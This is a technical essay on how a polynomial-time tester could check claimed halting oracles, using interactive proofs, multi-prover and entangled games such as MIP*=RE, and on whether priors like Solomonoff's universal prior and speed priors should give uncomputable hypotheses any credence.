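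In *Testing Hypercomputers*, Taranovsky (2012) worked out what a tester limited to polynomial time could check if someone built devices said to solve the halting problem. He would believe such devices because their answers look right and nature is not perverse. He compared this to believing that the world existed in 10,000 BC, rather than appearing a year later with all the traces of an earlier past. He then asked which individual answers a tester could trust without assuming that nature is not perverse, and distinguished three situations.

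A tester with no source of randomness can get trustworthy answers only to NP problems. A halting oracle prints only one bit at a time, but the tester can still get a full colouring out of it. The tester writes a program that tries all colourings in which the first point is red and halts if it finds a valid one, then asks the box whether the program halts. If the answer is no, the tester tries green. If that fails too, only blue is left, so each point takes at most two questions. With Dai's box, which answers one question an hour, a network of 100 points would take at most 200 hours. The tester can then check the colouring without trusting the box. But if the box reports that no colouring exists, the tester has no comparable check.

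### One box and random questions

Randomness lets a tester check some answers of this negative kind. Leitsch and colleagues give the example of a box that reports that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the box which one it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough box can always answer correctly. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled copy contains no information about which one the tester picked, and the box can only guess. A box that is guessing has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

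Procedures like this are called interactive proofs. A prover with any amount of computing power answers questions from a verifier limited to polynomial time. The class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is equal to PSPACE. The main technique in the proof of this theorem is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with exponentially many terms.

Suppose the tester wants to know how many of the eight ways to assign true or false to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ satisfy the formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_3$)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial

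$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3) = (x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1+x_1x_3)$$

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The answer is therefore the sum of $g$ over all eight assignments, which is 4. To avoid adding up the terms, the tester asks the box for the polynomial $s_1(X)$ that results from setting $x_1 = X$ and summing over the other two variables. The tester checks that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)$ equals the claimed total, picks a random number for $X$, and asks the box to justify the resulting value in the same way using the next variable. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 101, so $-4$ below is another way to write 97.

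| Round | Polynomial from the box | Tester's check | Random number | Value to justify next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2+X-X^2$ | $2+2=4$ | 3 | $-4$ |
| 2 | $2X-3$ | $-3-1=-4$ | 5 | $7$ |
| 3 | $14-21X$ | $14-7=7$ | 2 | $-28$ |

At the end, the tester calculates $g(3,5,2)$, which is indeed $-28$, and accepts. This is the only time the tester has to evaluate $g$.

Now suppose the box claims that the total is 5. It has to send a false polynomial in round 1, because the true one would fail the check. It could send $2+2X-X^2$, which gives $2+3=5$. At $X=3$ this equals $-1$, where the true value is $-4$, so round 2 starts from another false value. The box can pass every check only if, in some round, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the tester's random number. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the chance of this in round 1 is at most 2 in 101. The later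 polynomials are linear and add at most 1 in 101 each, so the total chance is at most about 4 per cent. The tester can make this chance as small as needed by using a larger prime.

For a formula with 100 variables, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, too many to add up, but the tester needs only 100 short rounds to check the sum. The protocol for all of PSPACE also handles statements that alternate between "for all" and "there is", using extra rounds to keep the polynomials small.

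The tester must keep each random number secret until the box has sent the polynomial that the number will be used to check. If the first number were predictably 3, the box could send a false polynomial with the correct value at 3. This is why Taranovsky's tester can't verify claims outside NP without randomness.

A genuine halting oracle can act as the prover if the tester asks it about a program that computes the required polynomial by brute force and halts if a particular bit of it is 1. A fake oracle can also act as the prover. If its builder knows the polynomial-time test that a single box will face, a fake with a polynomial amount of memory and enough time can go through all the ways the test might continue and choose the answer with the best chance of passing, so it does at least as well as a genuine oracle. Taranovsky derives his upper limits in a similar way, by asking how much computation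 would be enough to fool everyone else. Making the box a quantum computer doesn't change what the tester can check, since *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) notes that interactive proofs with a single quantum prover can verify the same class of problems as those with a classical prover.

A tester can also time the answers. Leitsch and colleagues imagine test questions that humans have already settled, some with short proofs and some with long ones. If the box took equally long over all of them, this would suggest that it was not searching for proofs. Leitsch and colleagues do not regard this as verification, and a fake oracle could delay its quick answers to match its slow ones. Dai's box takes an hour over every question, so a fake could hide any differences in computing time that fit within the hour.

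### Two boxes that cannot communicate

With two boxes, a tester can question them separately and compare their answers, as the police do with two suspects. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *MIP\* = RE*. Suppose every point in a large network has the same number of lines, and someone wants to divide the points into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. The tester knows that the best division has either at least 90 per cent of the lines running between its groups or at most 60 per cent. The boxes claim that it has at least 90 per cent.

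The tester picks a random line and sends each box one of the line's two endpoints, also chosen at random. Each box replies with 0 or 1 for the group its point belongs to. The answers must match if both boxes got the same point and differ otherwise. When a 90 per cent division exists, boxes that stick to it pass at least 95 per cent of the time. When none exists, the boxes pass at most 90 per cent of the time. A thousand repetitions are enough to tell the two cases apart with less than a 1 per cent chance of error.

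The test works only if the boxes cannot communicate. Otherwise, they could compare the points they received and pass every time, whatever the network looked like. Without communication, each box has to answer as if from a fixed list, and the lists must be nearly the same for the boxes to agree on repeated points.

The tester handles only two points at a time. If the network has $2^{100}$ points and a short rule describes its lines, each question is a 100-bit label. This saving was the starting point for the theorem that the problems a verifier can check with several isolated provers (the class MIP) are exactly those in NEXP. Isolated provers correspond to Taranovsky's third situation. In his second, where the tester has randomness but the devices can communicate without any visible connection, the limit is still PSPACE.

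A tester could make sure that two alien boxes are isolated by keeping them so far apart that each must answer before light could arrive from the other, since no signal travels faster than light according to known physics. If the boxes have an hour per question, they would have to be more than a light-hour apart, which is farther than Jupiter ever gets from Earth. But the aliens claim that their boxes rely on unknown physics. A tester who takes this claim seriously has less reason to trust the speed limit, and therefore less reason to trust the test.

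### Entangled boxes

Two isolated devices can share quantum entanglement. Their measurement results can then be correlated in ways that no pair of prepared lists could reproduce, although neither device can use the entanglement to send a message. In one well-known game, two players each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. Their answers must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise. They can win at most 75 per cent of the time without entanglement, but about 85 per cent with it.

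Entanglement between boxes could hurt or help a tester. It might let the boxes cheat on tests they would otherwise fail, or it might let the tester set harder tests that only entangled boxes can pass. Researchers first defined $\mathrm{MIP}^*$, the class of problems that a verifier can check with isolated entangled provers, around 2003. Aaronson recalls in *MIP*=RE* that he knew of nobody at the time who seriously thought the class might include the halting problem.

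Ji and colleagues proved that a tester with limited time can check a claim that a program halts by questioning two entangled boxes. For every program $M$, they construct a game with one question to each box. If $M$ halts, entangled boxes can win with probability 1. If it never halts, no entangled boxes can win with probability greater than 1/2, so their chance of winning twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The tester's work depends on the length of $M$, not on how long $M$ runs. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes the result as a physical experiment of limited duration that certifies a computation of unlimited duration.

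A tester without a time limit wouldn't need any of this, because the difficulty was to avoid running the program for a long time. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) points out that a prover could state how many steps the program takes, and the tester could run it for that long. One checks Taylor's constructive oracle this way.

The proof does this by compression. It begins with a simple game in which the tester can directly check whether $M$ halts within $n$ steps, and the boxes can win if it does. Compression turns this into a game that is no harder for the tester, but the boxes can win it if $M$ halts within $2^n$ steps. Starting with 10 steps, one compression covers 1,024 steps and another covers $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. The final game refers to its own compressed version, so it covers every number of steps at once. Each compression also increases the entanglement the boxes need,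 and if $M$ never halts, no finite amount is enough to win more than half the time.

This appears to conflict with a proof by Leitsch and colleagues that polynomial-time verification of an undecidable problem is impossible, but their argument is about written proofs. If a computable function limited the length of those proofs, a program could decide the problem by listing every string up to that length and checking each one. The same kind of search works against one box, or against two without entanglement, because the possible strategies are limited. With entanglement, there is no computable limit on how much entanglement the boxes might need, so a program searching for a winning strategy has no point at which it can stop and rule one out.

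The search does succeed whenever a winning strategy exists, so entangled boxes can't also prove every true "never halts" claim. If they could, an ordinary computer could take any program and search at the same time for a strategy that proves it halts and for one that proves it never does. One of the searches would succeed, and the computer would have solved the halting problem. The consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is a "never halts" claim, because it means that a program looking for a contradiction never halts. Entangled provers therefore aren't guaranteed to be able to prove it, though a commenter on Aaronson's post had briefly hoped that talking to them would convince him of it.

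Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, offers a proof that the reverse holds under a different mathematical description of entanglement. In the standard description, each box has its own separate part of the quantum system. In the more general "commuting-operator" description, both boxes act on one system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Boxes with this kind of entanglement could prove every true "never halts", but not every true "halts". A tester could trust a pass under either description, since the second allows everything the first does. However, real boxes may be unable to pass. Tobias Fritz, another commenter on Aaronson's post, argued that quantum field theory probably permits only the correlations the standard description allows. An experiment could in principle show otherwise, but the known game for it has about $10^{20}$ possible questions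 and answers, which Lin calls impractical.

What a tester can check therefore depends on what the tester assumes about the boxes:

| Assumption | Answers that short tests can verify |
|---|---|
| No randomness for the tester | NP |
| Randomness, but the boxes may communicate | PSPACE |
| Isolated boxes without entanglement | NEXP |
| Isolated boxes with standard entanglement | Every true "halts" |
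| Isolated boxes with commuting-operator entanglement | Every true "never halts" |
| Isolated boxes with any correlation that sends no message | Problems solvable in exponential time |

The last line comes from Aaronson. If unknown physics allowed stronger correlations than entanglement does, the boxes could cheat more easily and the tests would weaken again.

Even a perfect record in the halting games would not show that the boxes compute anything uncomputable. Each series of wins certifies that one program halts, which an ordinary computer could have discovered by running it. Two fake oracles with enough time and entanglement could then search for a winning strategy and follow it. The games do rule out boxes that guess or make mistakes about those programs, so the tester can rely on the answers without knowing what kind of device produced them.

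### Does the answer test the mathematics or the physics?

Some of the most interesting questions for a halting oracle have answers that mathematicians can't check by other means. Chow described asking a supposed oracle about a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus a "humongous cardinal" axiom, which asserts that some extremely large infinite set exists. The box prints that the program doesn't halt. Chow offered three interpretations. The answer might increase one's confidence that the axioms are consistent. Someone who already believed they were might take it as a successful test of the physical theory behind the box. Or it might provide no information about either.

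Under Bayes' rule, both kinds of confidence can change at once, and how they change depends on what else the box might be. Suppose an evaluator gives the axioms a 90 per cent chance of being consistent and the box an independent 50 per cent chance of being genuine. The table shows the credences after the box prints "does not halt". The fake in the second row prints this unless it finds a contradiction, and any contradiction would be too long for it to find.

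| If the box is not genuine, it is | Axioms consistent | Box genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A box that tosses a coin | 90% → 96.4% | 50% → 64.3% |
| A fake that prints "does not halt" by default | 90% → 94.7% | 50% → 47.4% |

If the alternative to a genuine oracle is the coin-tossing box, Chow's first two interpretations are both right. If the alternative is the fake, the output supports the consistency of the axioms but is evidence against the box being genuine, because the fake was certain to print "does not halt", whereas a genuine oracle would have printed "halts" if the axioms were inconsistent. The third interpretation is correct only in special cases, such as when the evaluator is already certain that the box is this fake.

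Chow thought that discussions of hypercomputers focused too much on whether anyone could build one, and too little on whether anyone could come to believe that a particular machine was one. Taranovsky gives an example where belief in the machine would still leave its answers open to interpretation. Suppose a computer claims to determine the truth of statements about all real numbers, and its results look fine except that it reports that every real number is "constructible", that is, appears in a certain step-by-step construction of sets due to Gödel. This could mean that every real number is constructible, or that some are not and the computer considers only those that are, so the physical theory behind it needs rewording. Taranovsky prefers the second interpretation but accepts that others may choose the first. Both predict the same output for every question, so even a tester with unlimited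 time could not use the computer to decide between them.

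## Should uncomputable hypotheses get any credence at all?

Solomonoff's universal prior is the best-known attempt to set starting credences for every question at once. It gives halting oracles zero credence, as does the fraud-prevention AI in Dai's story. Critics object that the prior therefore fails to represent something that could be true, and defenders reply that this makes its predictions almost no worse.

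### The universal prior

Suppose the evaluator's observations arrive as a string of bits, $x$. A forecaster $\nu$ is a rule that gives every finite string a probability $\nu(x)$, and therefore also gives a probability to each next bit. The universal prior mixes all the forecasters that a program can compute:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

$K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The full definition also includes forecasters that a program can only approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter describe an equivalent construction in which a universal computer runs on random bits and $M(x)$ is the probability that its output begins with $x$.

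No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

This is the dominance inequality. To turn it into a statement about predictions, we can charge a forecaster $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever it gives probability $p$ to the bit that actually comes next. Certainty in the right bit costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. The charges for a whole string add up to minus the logarithm of the string's probability, so taking logarithms gives

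$$\mathrm{Loss}_M(x) \le \mathrm{Loss}_\nu(x) + K(\nu)$$

The bound holds for every string, whatever produced it. If a 100-bit program generates the observations, the forecaster that runs this program loses nothing, and $M$ loses at most 100 bits in total, even over an endless sequence. So $M$ gives the right bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times.

These formulas don't include running time. A program that needs $2^{1000}$ steps for each bit gets the same weight as an equally long program that needs a millisecond. (The next section covers priors that penalize long running times.) The fake oracle that searches for proofs of up to 3^^^3 bits gets substantial weight because its program is short, while a genuine halting oracle gets zero weight because no program computes it. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that adding all the uncomputable hypotheses to the mixture with zero weight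 would not change any prediction.

### The same fault one level up

Letting the programs in the mixture consult a halting oracle repairs this case, because the hypothesis that the aliens' box is genuine then has a short program and a positive weight. But the proof that no program solves the halting problem also works for programs with an oracle, so none of them can decide which programs with an oracle halt. If other aliens offer a box that they say decides this, the new prior assigns their claim zero credence.

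Dai's list *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* considers a much broader prior, which gives weight to everything describable in a powerful logical language. Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A device that reports which of those sentences are true therefore cannot be described in the language, so the prior gives it zero probability, whereas Dai thinks we would give it a small positive one.

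One commenter thought zero might be the correct credence, because a device that could report every truth about the universe would have to answer questions about its own output. The reply was that the device reports only truths of a particular logic. The commenter then tried to describe it within set theory, as a device that prints "true" for sentences that hold in every universe small enough to be a set. The reply pointed to the negation of the axioms of set theory. If no set is large enough to satisfy the axioms, the commenter's device prints "true" for this sentence, while Dai's intended device prints "false". The two did not agree on whether such a set exists.

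*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives an argument that covers all these repairs. Berry's paradox is that the phrase "the smallest whole number not definable in under twenty words" seems to define that number in under twenty words. Dai takes any prior $P$ over the whole numbers. Its probabilities add up to at most 1, so only finitely many numbers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more, and there must be a smallest number $x$ with a probability below that. "The smallest number with probability below 1/3^^^3 under $P$" is a short description of $x$, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give $x$ more than 1/3^^^3, but by definition $P$ gives it less.

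A commenter objected that the universal prior gives no credit for this description, since nobody can use it to compute $x$. Dai sees this as the prior's flaw, because uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds $x$ and shows it to us. Another commenter noted that $x$ has no short description if $P$ is complicated enough. But defining $P$ would then take about $\log_2(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3)$ bits, far more than anyone could write down.

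The researcher Abram Demski asked whether the argument depends on only description length mattering. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. For each $n$, let $x_n$ be the smallest number whose probability under $P$ is below 1/3^^^n. A new prior $P'$ gives $x_n$ a probability of $1/3^n$ and shrinks the remaining probabilities to make room. For $n = 2$, the threshold is 1 in 7.6 trillion and the new probability is 1/9, so $P'$ gives $x_2$ at least 847 billion times as much probability as $P$ does. This ratio grows without limit as $n$ increases, so $P$ cannot dominate $P'$ the way $M$ dominates every computable forecaster. Defining $P'$ takes a language at most one level above the one that defines $P$.

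If the argument is right, every definable prior leaves out some definable hypothesis. This weakens the objection that the universal prior leaves some out, since any replacement would too. A critic needs some other reason to prefer a prior that includes hypotheses involving halting oracles over one that excludes them.

### Matching every computable reasoner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, replied to Dai that the aim of using the universal prior is to do as well as any computable probability distribution over the universe, which does not require assuming that the universe is computable. Suppose a scientist becomes convinced that the aliens' box is genuine and makes forecasts accordingly. These forecasts can be computable even though the hypothesis behind them is not. If a program could reproduce the scientist's reasoning, the scientist is one of the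 forecasters in the mixture, and $M$'s total loss exceeds the scientist's by at most the length of that program.

Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the universal prior at this game, but proposed a different game. A being with a hypercomputer works out which bit $M$ assigns a higher probability and always makes the other bit come next. A player who uses $M$ to guess is wrong every time, while a player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often.

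Yudkowsky objected to judging $M$ by its number of errors. A player who forecasts 50 per cent every time loses one bit per round, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 rounds. By the dominance inequality, $M$ loses at most a small constant more than that, even though it favours the wrong bit in every round. Its probabilities must therefore approach 50 per cent. Yudkowsky also asked for a case in which no superior intelligence works against the player.

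Dai built a sequence from the busy beaver numbers, the record running times of halting programs. It has BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on. In each round, the player can bet on 1 and receive a sure payment of $2^{-100}$, or bet on 0 and win 1 if the next bit is a zero. After the first few blocks, the zeros are so far apart that a person can prove that continuing to bet on 1 is better than continuing to bet on 0.

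A player who maximises expected winnings under $M$ bets on 0 whenever its probability exceeds $2^{-100}$. Rathmanner and Hutter show why this strategy fails. After a sequence of $n$ ones, $M$ gives a zero a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, which is larger when $n$ has a short description, so it is larger after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. In Dai's game, the player would bet on 0 at positions such as exactly twice the length of the previous block, and these bets lose in all later blocks. Each bet loses only $2^{-100}$, but there are infinitely many blocks, so the total loss grows without limit.

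The person who keeps betting on 1 is using facts about probabilities that nobody can compute. Dai concluded that uncomputable probabilities can guide a computable decision maker if it can prove which option has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky's guarantee still holds because it concerns logarithmic loss, but it does not ensure good decisions when a tiny difference in probability determines which bet is better.

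### Two million answers in 21 bits

Dai's halting box allows a more direct test of how much the universal prior loses by leaving out the oracle. A fake oracle could store the answers for all 2,097,150 programs of up to 20 bits in a table, but a much shorter program can produce the same table from the number of those programs that halt. That number is at most 2,097,150, so it fits in 21 bits.

Suppose the count is 1,200,000. The program runs all the candidates in parallel, one step of each at a time, and records which ones stop. Once 1,200,000 have stopped, the others will never stop, so the program prints two million correct answers.

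The program has to run until the slowest of the halting candidates stops, and no computable function of the length limit bounds this time. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running every candidate for that long, since any still running would never stop. But the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so this program gets the full weight for its length.

We can now bound $M$'s loss when the box answers questions about all programs in order of length. For programs of up to $L$ bits, the count takes $L+1$ bits. The program also has to contain $L$ itself, which takes about $2\log_2 L$ bits in a code that marks its own end. The remaining instructions are the same for every $L$. If they take $c$ bits, the dominance inequality gives

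$$\mathrm{Loss}_M \le L + 1 + 2\log_2 L + c$$

up to rounding. The number of questions is about $n = 2^{L+1}$, so the loss grows roughly as $\log_2 n$. Doubling the number of questions adds about one bit. This use of the count is known as Barzdin's lemma.

The table below assumes that $c$ is 1,000 bits. The last column is for an imaginary evaluator who gives 1 per cent credence to the hypothesis that the box is a genuine oracle and 99 per cent to $M$, and who can work out everything the oracle hypothesis predicts. By the dominance inequality, this evaluator loses at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

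| Longest program | Number of questions | Most that $M$ can lose | Most that the imaginary evaluator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 million | 1,031 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 1,053 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 80 bits | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1,095 bits | 6.6 bits |

A forecaster that tosses a coin loses one bit per question, or 2.1 million bits in the first row. $M$ gives the wrong answer the higher probability on at most 1,031 of those questions. Leaving out the oracle therefore adds very little loss, and the average added loss per question tends to zero.

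$M$ can't do much better than this, for a reason that resembles Berry's paradox. Suppose a program much shorter than $L$ bits could print the table for all programs of up to $L$ bits. A slightly longer program could use the table to run every one of those programs that halts, collect the outputs, and print the first string that is not among them. But this program would also have fewer than $L$ bits, so its output would have to be among those it collected, which is a contradiction.

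A tester who chooses the questions can concentrate $M$'s loss in a few of them. For any number $k$, one can write a program that runs all two million candidates in parallel and halts once $k$ of them have halted. By asking a genuine oracle whether such programs halt, and halving the range of possible counts each time, the tester can find exactly how many candidates halt in 21 questions. Dai's box would take 21 hours to answer them, compared with 239 years to answer a separate question about every candidate. When $L$ is large, the 21 answers look almost random to any predictor without an oracle, so $M$ loses nearly one bit on each.

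For prediction in the standard order, the calculation supports Yudkowsky, but it doesn't settle what the evaluator should believe. Every program in the mixture eventually gives a wrong answer about halting, and $M$ keeps predicting the box's answers well only because its weight moves to longer and longer programs. At any stage, $M$ may give a probability close to 1 to the next million answers all being right, but it always gives exactly zero probability to the box being right forever. An evaluator with this prior could rely on the box every day while certain that it is a fake. This does little harm to a buyer, but it doesn't answer Dai's complaint that a human would eventually accept the box as genuine.

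Kosoy takes a position between the two. An evaluator might become confident that a box is one of Taylor's arbitration oracles, which print the correct output of every program that halts. It would then have learned a computable property of the world, so its prior would not need uncomputable hypotheses. But the prior would need hypotheses that cover only part of what the evaluator sees, whereas each forecaster in $M$ has to predict all of it.

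### A prior that no computer can use

The universal prior is itself uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof using the sequence from Dai's first game, in which each bit is the one to which $M$ assigns lower probability. If a program could compute $M$, it could also produce this sequence, and $M$'s total loss on the sequence would then be at most the length of that program. But $M$ loses at least one bit in every round, which is a contradiction.

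They also work out how closely an ordinary program can approximate different versions of the prior:

| Quantity | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|
| $M(x)$, the probability of a string | Produce lower bounds that rise towards the right value |
| $M$'s probability for the next bit | Produce estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle |
| The same mixture without programs that stop printing | Not even that, for some choices of universal computer |

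In the first two cases, the program can never compute how far its current estimate is from the true value. For the first row, it runs all programs in parallel and adds the weight of each one that has printed $x$. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such sums, so a late addition to either can move it up or down. A genuine halting oracle would make the universal prior usable, because someone who had one could compute these forecasts to any desired precision, but the prior gives such a device zero credence.

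A bounded evaluator has to use something computable instead, and the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the universal prior then loses much of its appeal. His argument starts from a construction by Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior $p$, we can build a sequence $D$ by always choosing the next bit to be the one with lower probability under $p$. Because $p$ is computable, so is $D$. But $p$ gives each bit of $D$ a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 100 bits at most $2^{-100}$ and the whole sequence zero.

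Any evaluator that can run therefore gives zero credence to some computable hypotheses as well as to the uncomputable ones. Some of these computable hypotheses need only slightly more computation than the evaluator uses. If the evaluator takes a billion steps to make each forecast, a program can produce $D$ with little more than a billion steps per bit. The evaluator could add $D$ to its prior, but the new prior would have its own sequence of the same kind, so a regress like the one Dai describes above the universal prior also occurs below it.

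Neth's dilemma concerns two standard defences of the universal prior. Critics object that the prior depends on the programming language, because a program's length does. Defenders answer that if a 300-bit program lets one universal computer imitate another, the prior based on the first loses at most 300 bits more than the prior based on the second, and with enough data their forecasts almost surely converge. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that we can approximate it.

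Neth argues that the defenders cannot use both answers. A computable approximation $p$ gives probability zero to some sequence $D$, and another, $p'$, gives probability zero to a sequence $D'$, but $p$ may give $D'$ positive probability. The theorem that guarantees convergence does not apply when two priors disagree in this way about what has probability zero. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed that $p$ must then give positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence. One could admit only approximations that agree on what has probability zero, but they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance.

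A defender could say that the approximations are only tools for calculating, and that the evaluator's real credences are those of the universal prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have credences that it can't compute. He adds that his argument isn't a problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior free of substantive assumptions. Some of the guarantee survives approximation, because a computable mixture of a chosen list of forecasters still dominates every forecaster on the list, by the same one-line argument as before. But the list can't include every computable forecaster.

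### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kosoy's suggestion needs a predictor that can learn a rule about part of what it sees. Suppose two sealed boxes answer the same questions, and the evaluator records their answers alternately. The rule "each even bit repeats the bit before it" is computable even if the answers are not. But as Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, recounts, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed a sequence that always obeys this rule and on which $M$ never fully learns it. Infinitely often, $M$ gives the repeated bit a probability well below 1. (A version of $M$ rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to 1 does learn the rule.)

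Dominance doesn't prevent this because it compares $M$ only with complete forecasters. One such forecaster follows the rule on even bits and gives 50 per cent on odd bits. $M$ may do better than 50 per cent on the odd bits and lose that gain on the even bits without breaking the bound on the total.

The mixture does not contain a hypothesis that would make a better comparison, one that follows the rule on even bits and copies $M$'s forecasts on odd bits. If it did, the losses on the odd bits would cancel, and dominance would limit $M$'s loss on the even bits alone. Leike and Hutter use this hypothesis to show that no program can approximate $M$'s forecasts from below. If one could, the hypothesis would be in the mixture, and $M$ would have to learn the rule. Giving all the programs a halting oracle doesn't help, because they still can't approximate the new mixture's forecasts from below.

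Kusum, in a report from a research fellowship, uses a different kind of device, called a reflective oracle. Programs that can toss coins may query it to find out whether some program, possibly one that also uses the oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than a given threshold. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom avoids the usual contradiction. A program can query the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always prints 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so either answer is wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which equals the threshold, so a random answer is allowed. When a program runs for ever, the oracle may treat it as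 if it had printed either digit, much as Taylor's arbitration oracle may.

For a fixed reflective oracle $O$, the programs that use $O$ define a class of forecasters. Earlier work showed that one member dominates the whole class and that programs with access to $O$ can compute its forecasts. Kusum proves that any hypothesis computed from these forecasts also belongs to the class. The dominant forecaster's total loss therefore exceeds the hypothesis's by at most the length of the program that computes the hypothesis, plus a constant.

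This covers the rule about the two boxes, and looser rules as well. Suppose a rule says only that the probability of a 1 lies between two computable limits, which may depend on what has happened so far. Kusum compares the predictor with a copy of itself whose forecasts move to the nearest limit whenever they fall outside the range. If the limits have a description of $K$ bits and the true probabilities respect them, then

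$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t d_t^2\Bigr] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

where $d_t$ is the distance of the forecast from the permitted range at step $t$, and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 200 bits, for example, the predictor should miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 6,900 times in an endless sequence. The theorem requires the limits to be computable, but not the process that generates the bits. Within this class, it makes Kosoy's point precise, since the predictor can learn a computable property of a box without any hypothesis that describes the whole box.

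Kusum also proves that the predictor becomes calibrated on every sequence. Suppose that, over an endless series of forecasts close to 70 per cent, the event happened 80 per cent of the time. A copy of the predictor that raised these forecasts slightly would score a little better on average each time, and its total advantage would eventually exceed the limit set by dominance. The result holds even if every bit is the one to which the predictor gave the lower probability, because the forecasts then approach 50 per cent and about half the bits are ones.

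The predictor gives this contrary sequence a probability of zero, so reflective oracles don't remove Dai's regress. A program with access to $O$ can't produce the sequence, because it can't always tell which bit has the lower probability when the two are almost equal. No ordinary computer can replace $O$, because the predictor would then be a computable forecaster that dominates every other computable forecaster, and Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence to which it gives a probability of zero.

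## Should hypotheses that take longer to compute get less credence?

The universal prior charges a hypothesis for the length of its program and nothing for its running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both. If a program $p$ of $l(p)$ bits prints the string $x$ after $t(p,x)$ steps, its cost is its length plus the logarithm of its running time. The Levin complexity of $x$ is the lowest cost of any program that prints it:

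$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

Each doubling of the running time therefore costs as much as one more bit of program.

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) built a prior on the same idea, which he had first set out two years earlier in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He starts from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program of $l$ bits, for $l$ up to $i$, gets $2^{i-l}$ steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability. He aims for all the data that would take more than about $t$ steps to compute to have a total probability of about $1/t$.

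Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a variant that uses Levin's cost directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. They also show that Schmidhuber's original prior equals, up to a constant factor, the same sum with $2^{-2l(p)}$ in place of $2^{-l(p)}$. Length counts twice because a long program gets a small share of each phase, which delays it to a later, less probable phase, and Schmidhuber then multiplies by $2^{-l(p)}$ again.

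Penalizing running time can reverse which of two programs gets more credence. Suppose a 100-bit program and a 130-bit program print the same data, but the first takes $2^{60}$ steps and the second takes $2^{20}$. At a billion steps a second, the first runs for about 37 years and the second for about a millisecond.

| Prior | 100 bits, $2^{60}$ steps | 130 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | Which it favours |
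|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-130}$ | The short program, by $2^{30}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-160}$ | $2^{-150}$ | The fast program, by $2^{10}$ |
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | $2^{-260}$ | $2^{-280}$ | The short program, by $2^{20}$ |

So the prior that gave this family its name still prefers the 37-year program, by a factor of about a million.

### From slow to uncomputable

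Dividing a hypothesis's weight by its running time makes credence fall steadily as the hypothesis takes longer to compute. An uncomputable hypothesis is the limiting case, with infinite running time and zero weight.

The penalty for computing time grows slowly enough that many fake oracles remain plausible. A fake that tries every proof of up to 100 bits takes about $2^{100}$ steps per question, so $S_{Kt}$ gives it about $2^{100}$ times less weight than it would get based on length alone. A hundred more right answers, which would take about four days to collect from Dai's box, would offset that penalty relative to the hypothesis that the box tosses coins. The fake that searches proofs of up to 3^^^3 bits has a penalty of roughly 3^^^3 bits. Nobody could ever collect enough answers to offset that, so for practical purposes its credence is as low as the genuine oracle's.

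The evidence may not favor the stronger fake anyway. If the testers worked out the known answers in $2^{40}$ steps, a box that works them out in the same way gets a time penalty of only 40 bits, compared with 100 bits for the $2^{100}$-step fake. It therefore gets more credence than that fake unless its program is more than 60 bits longer. An evaluator with this prior tends to assume that the box is about as powerful as its answers so far have required.

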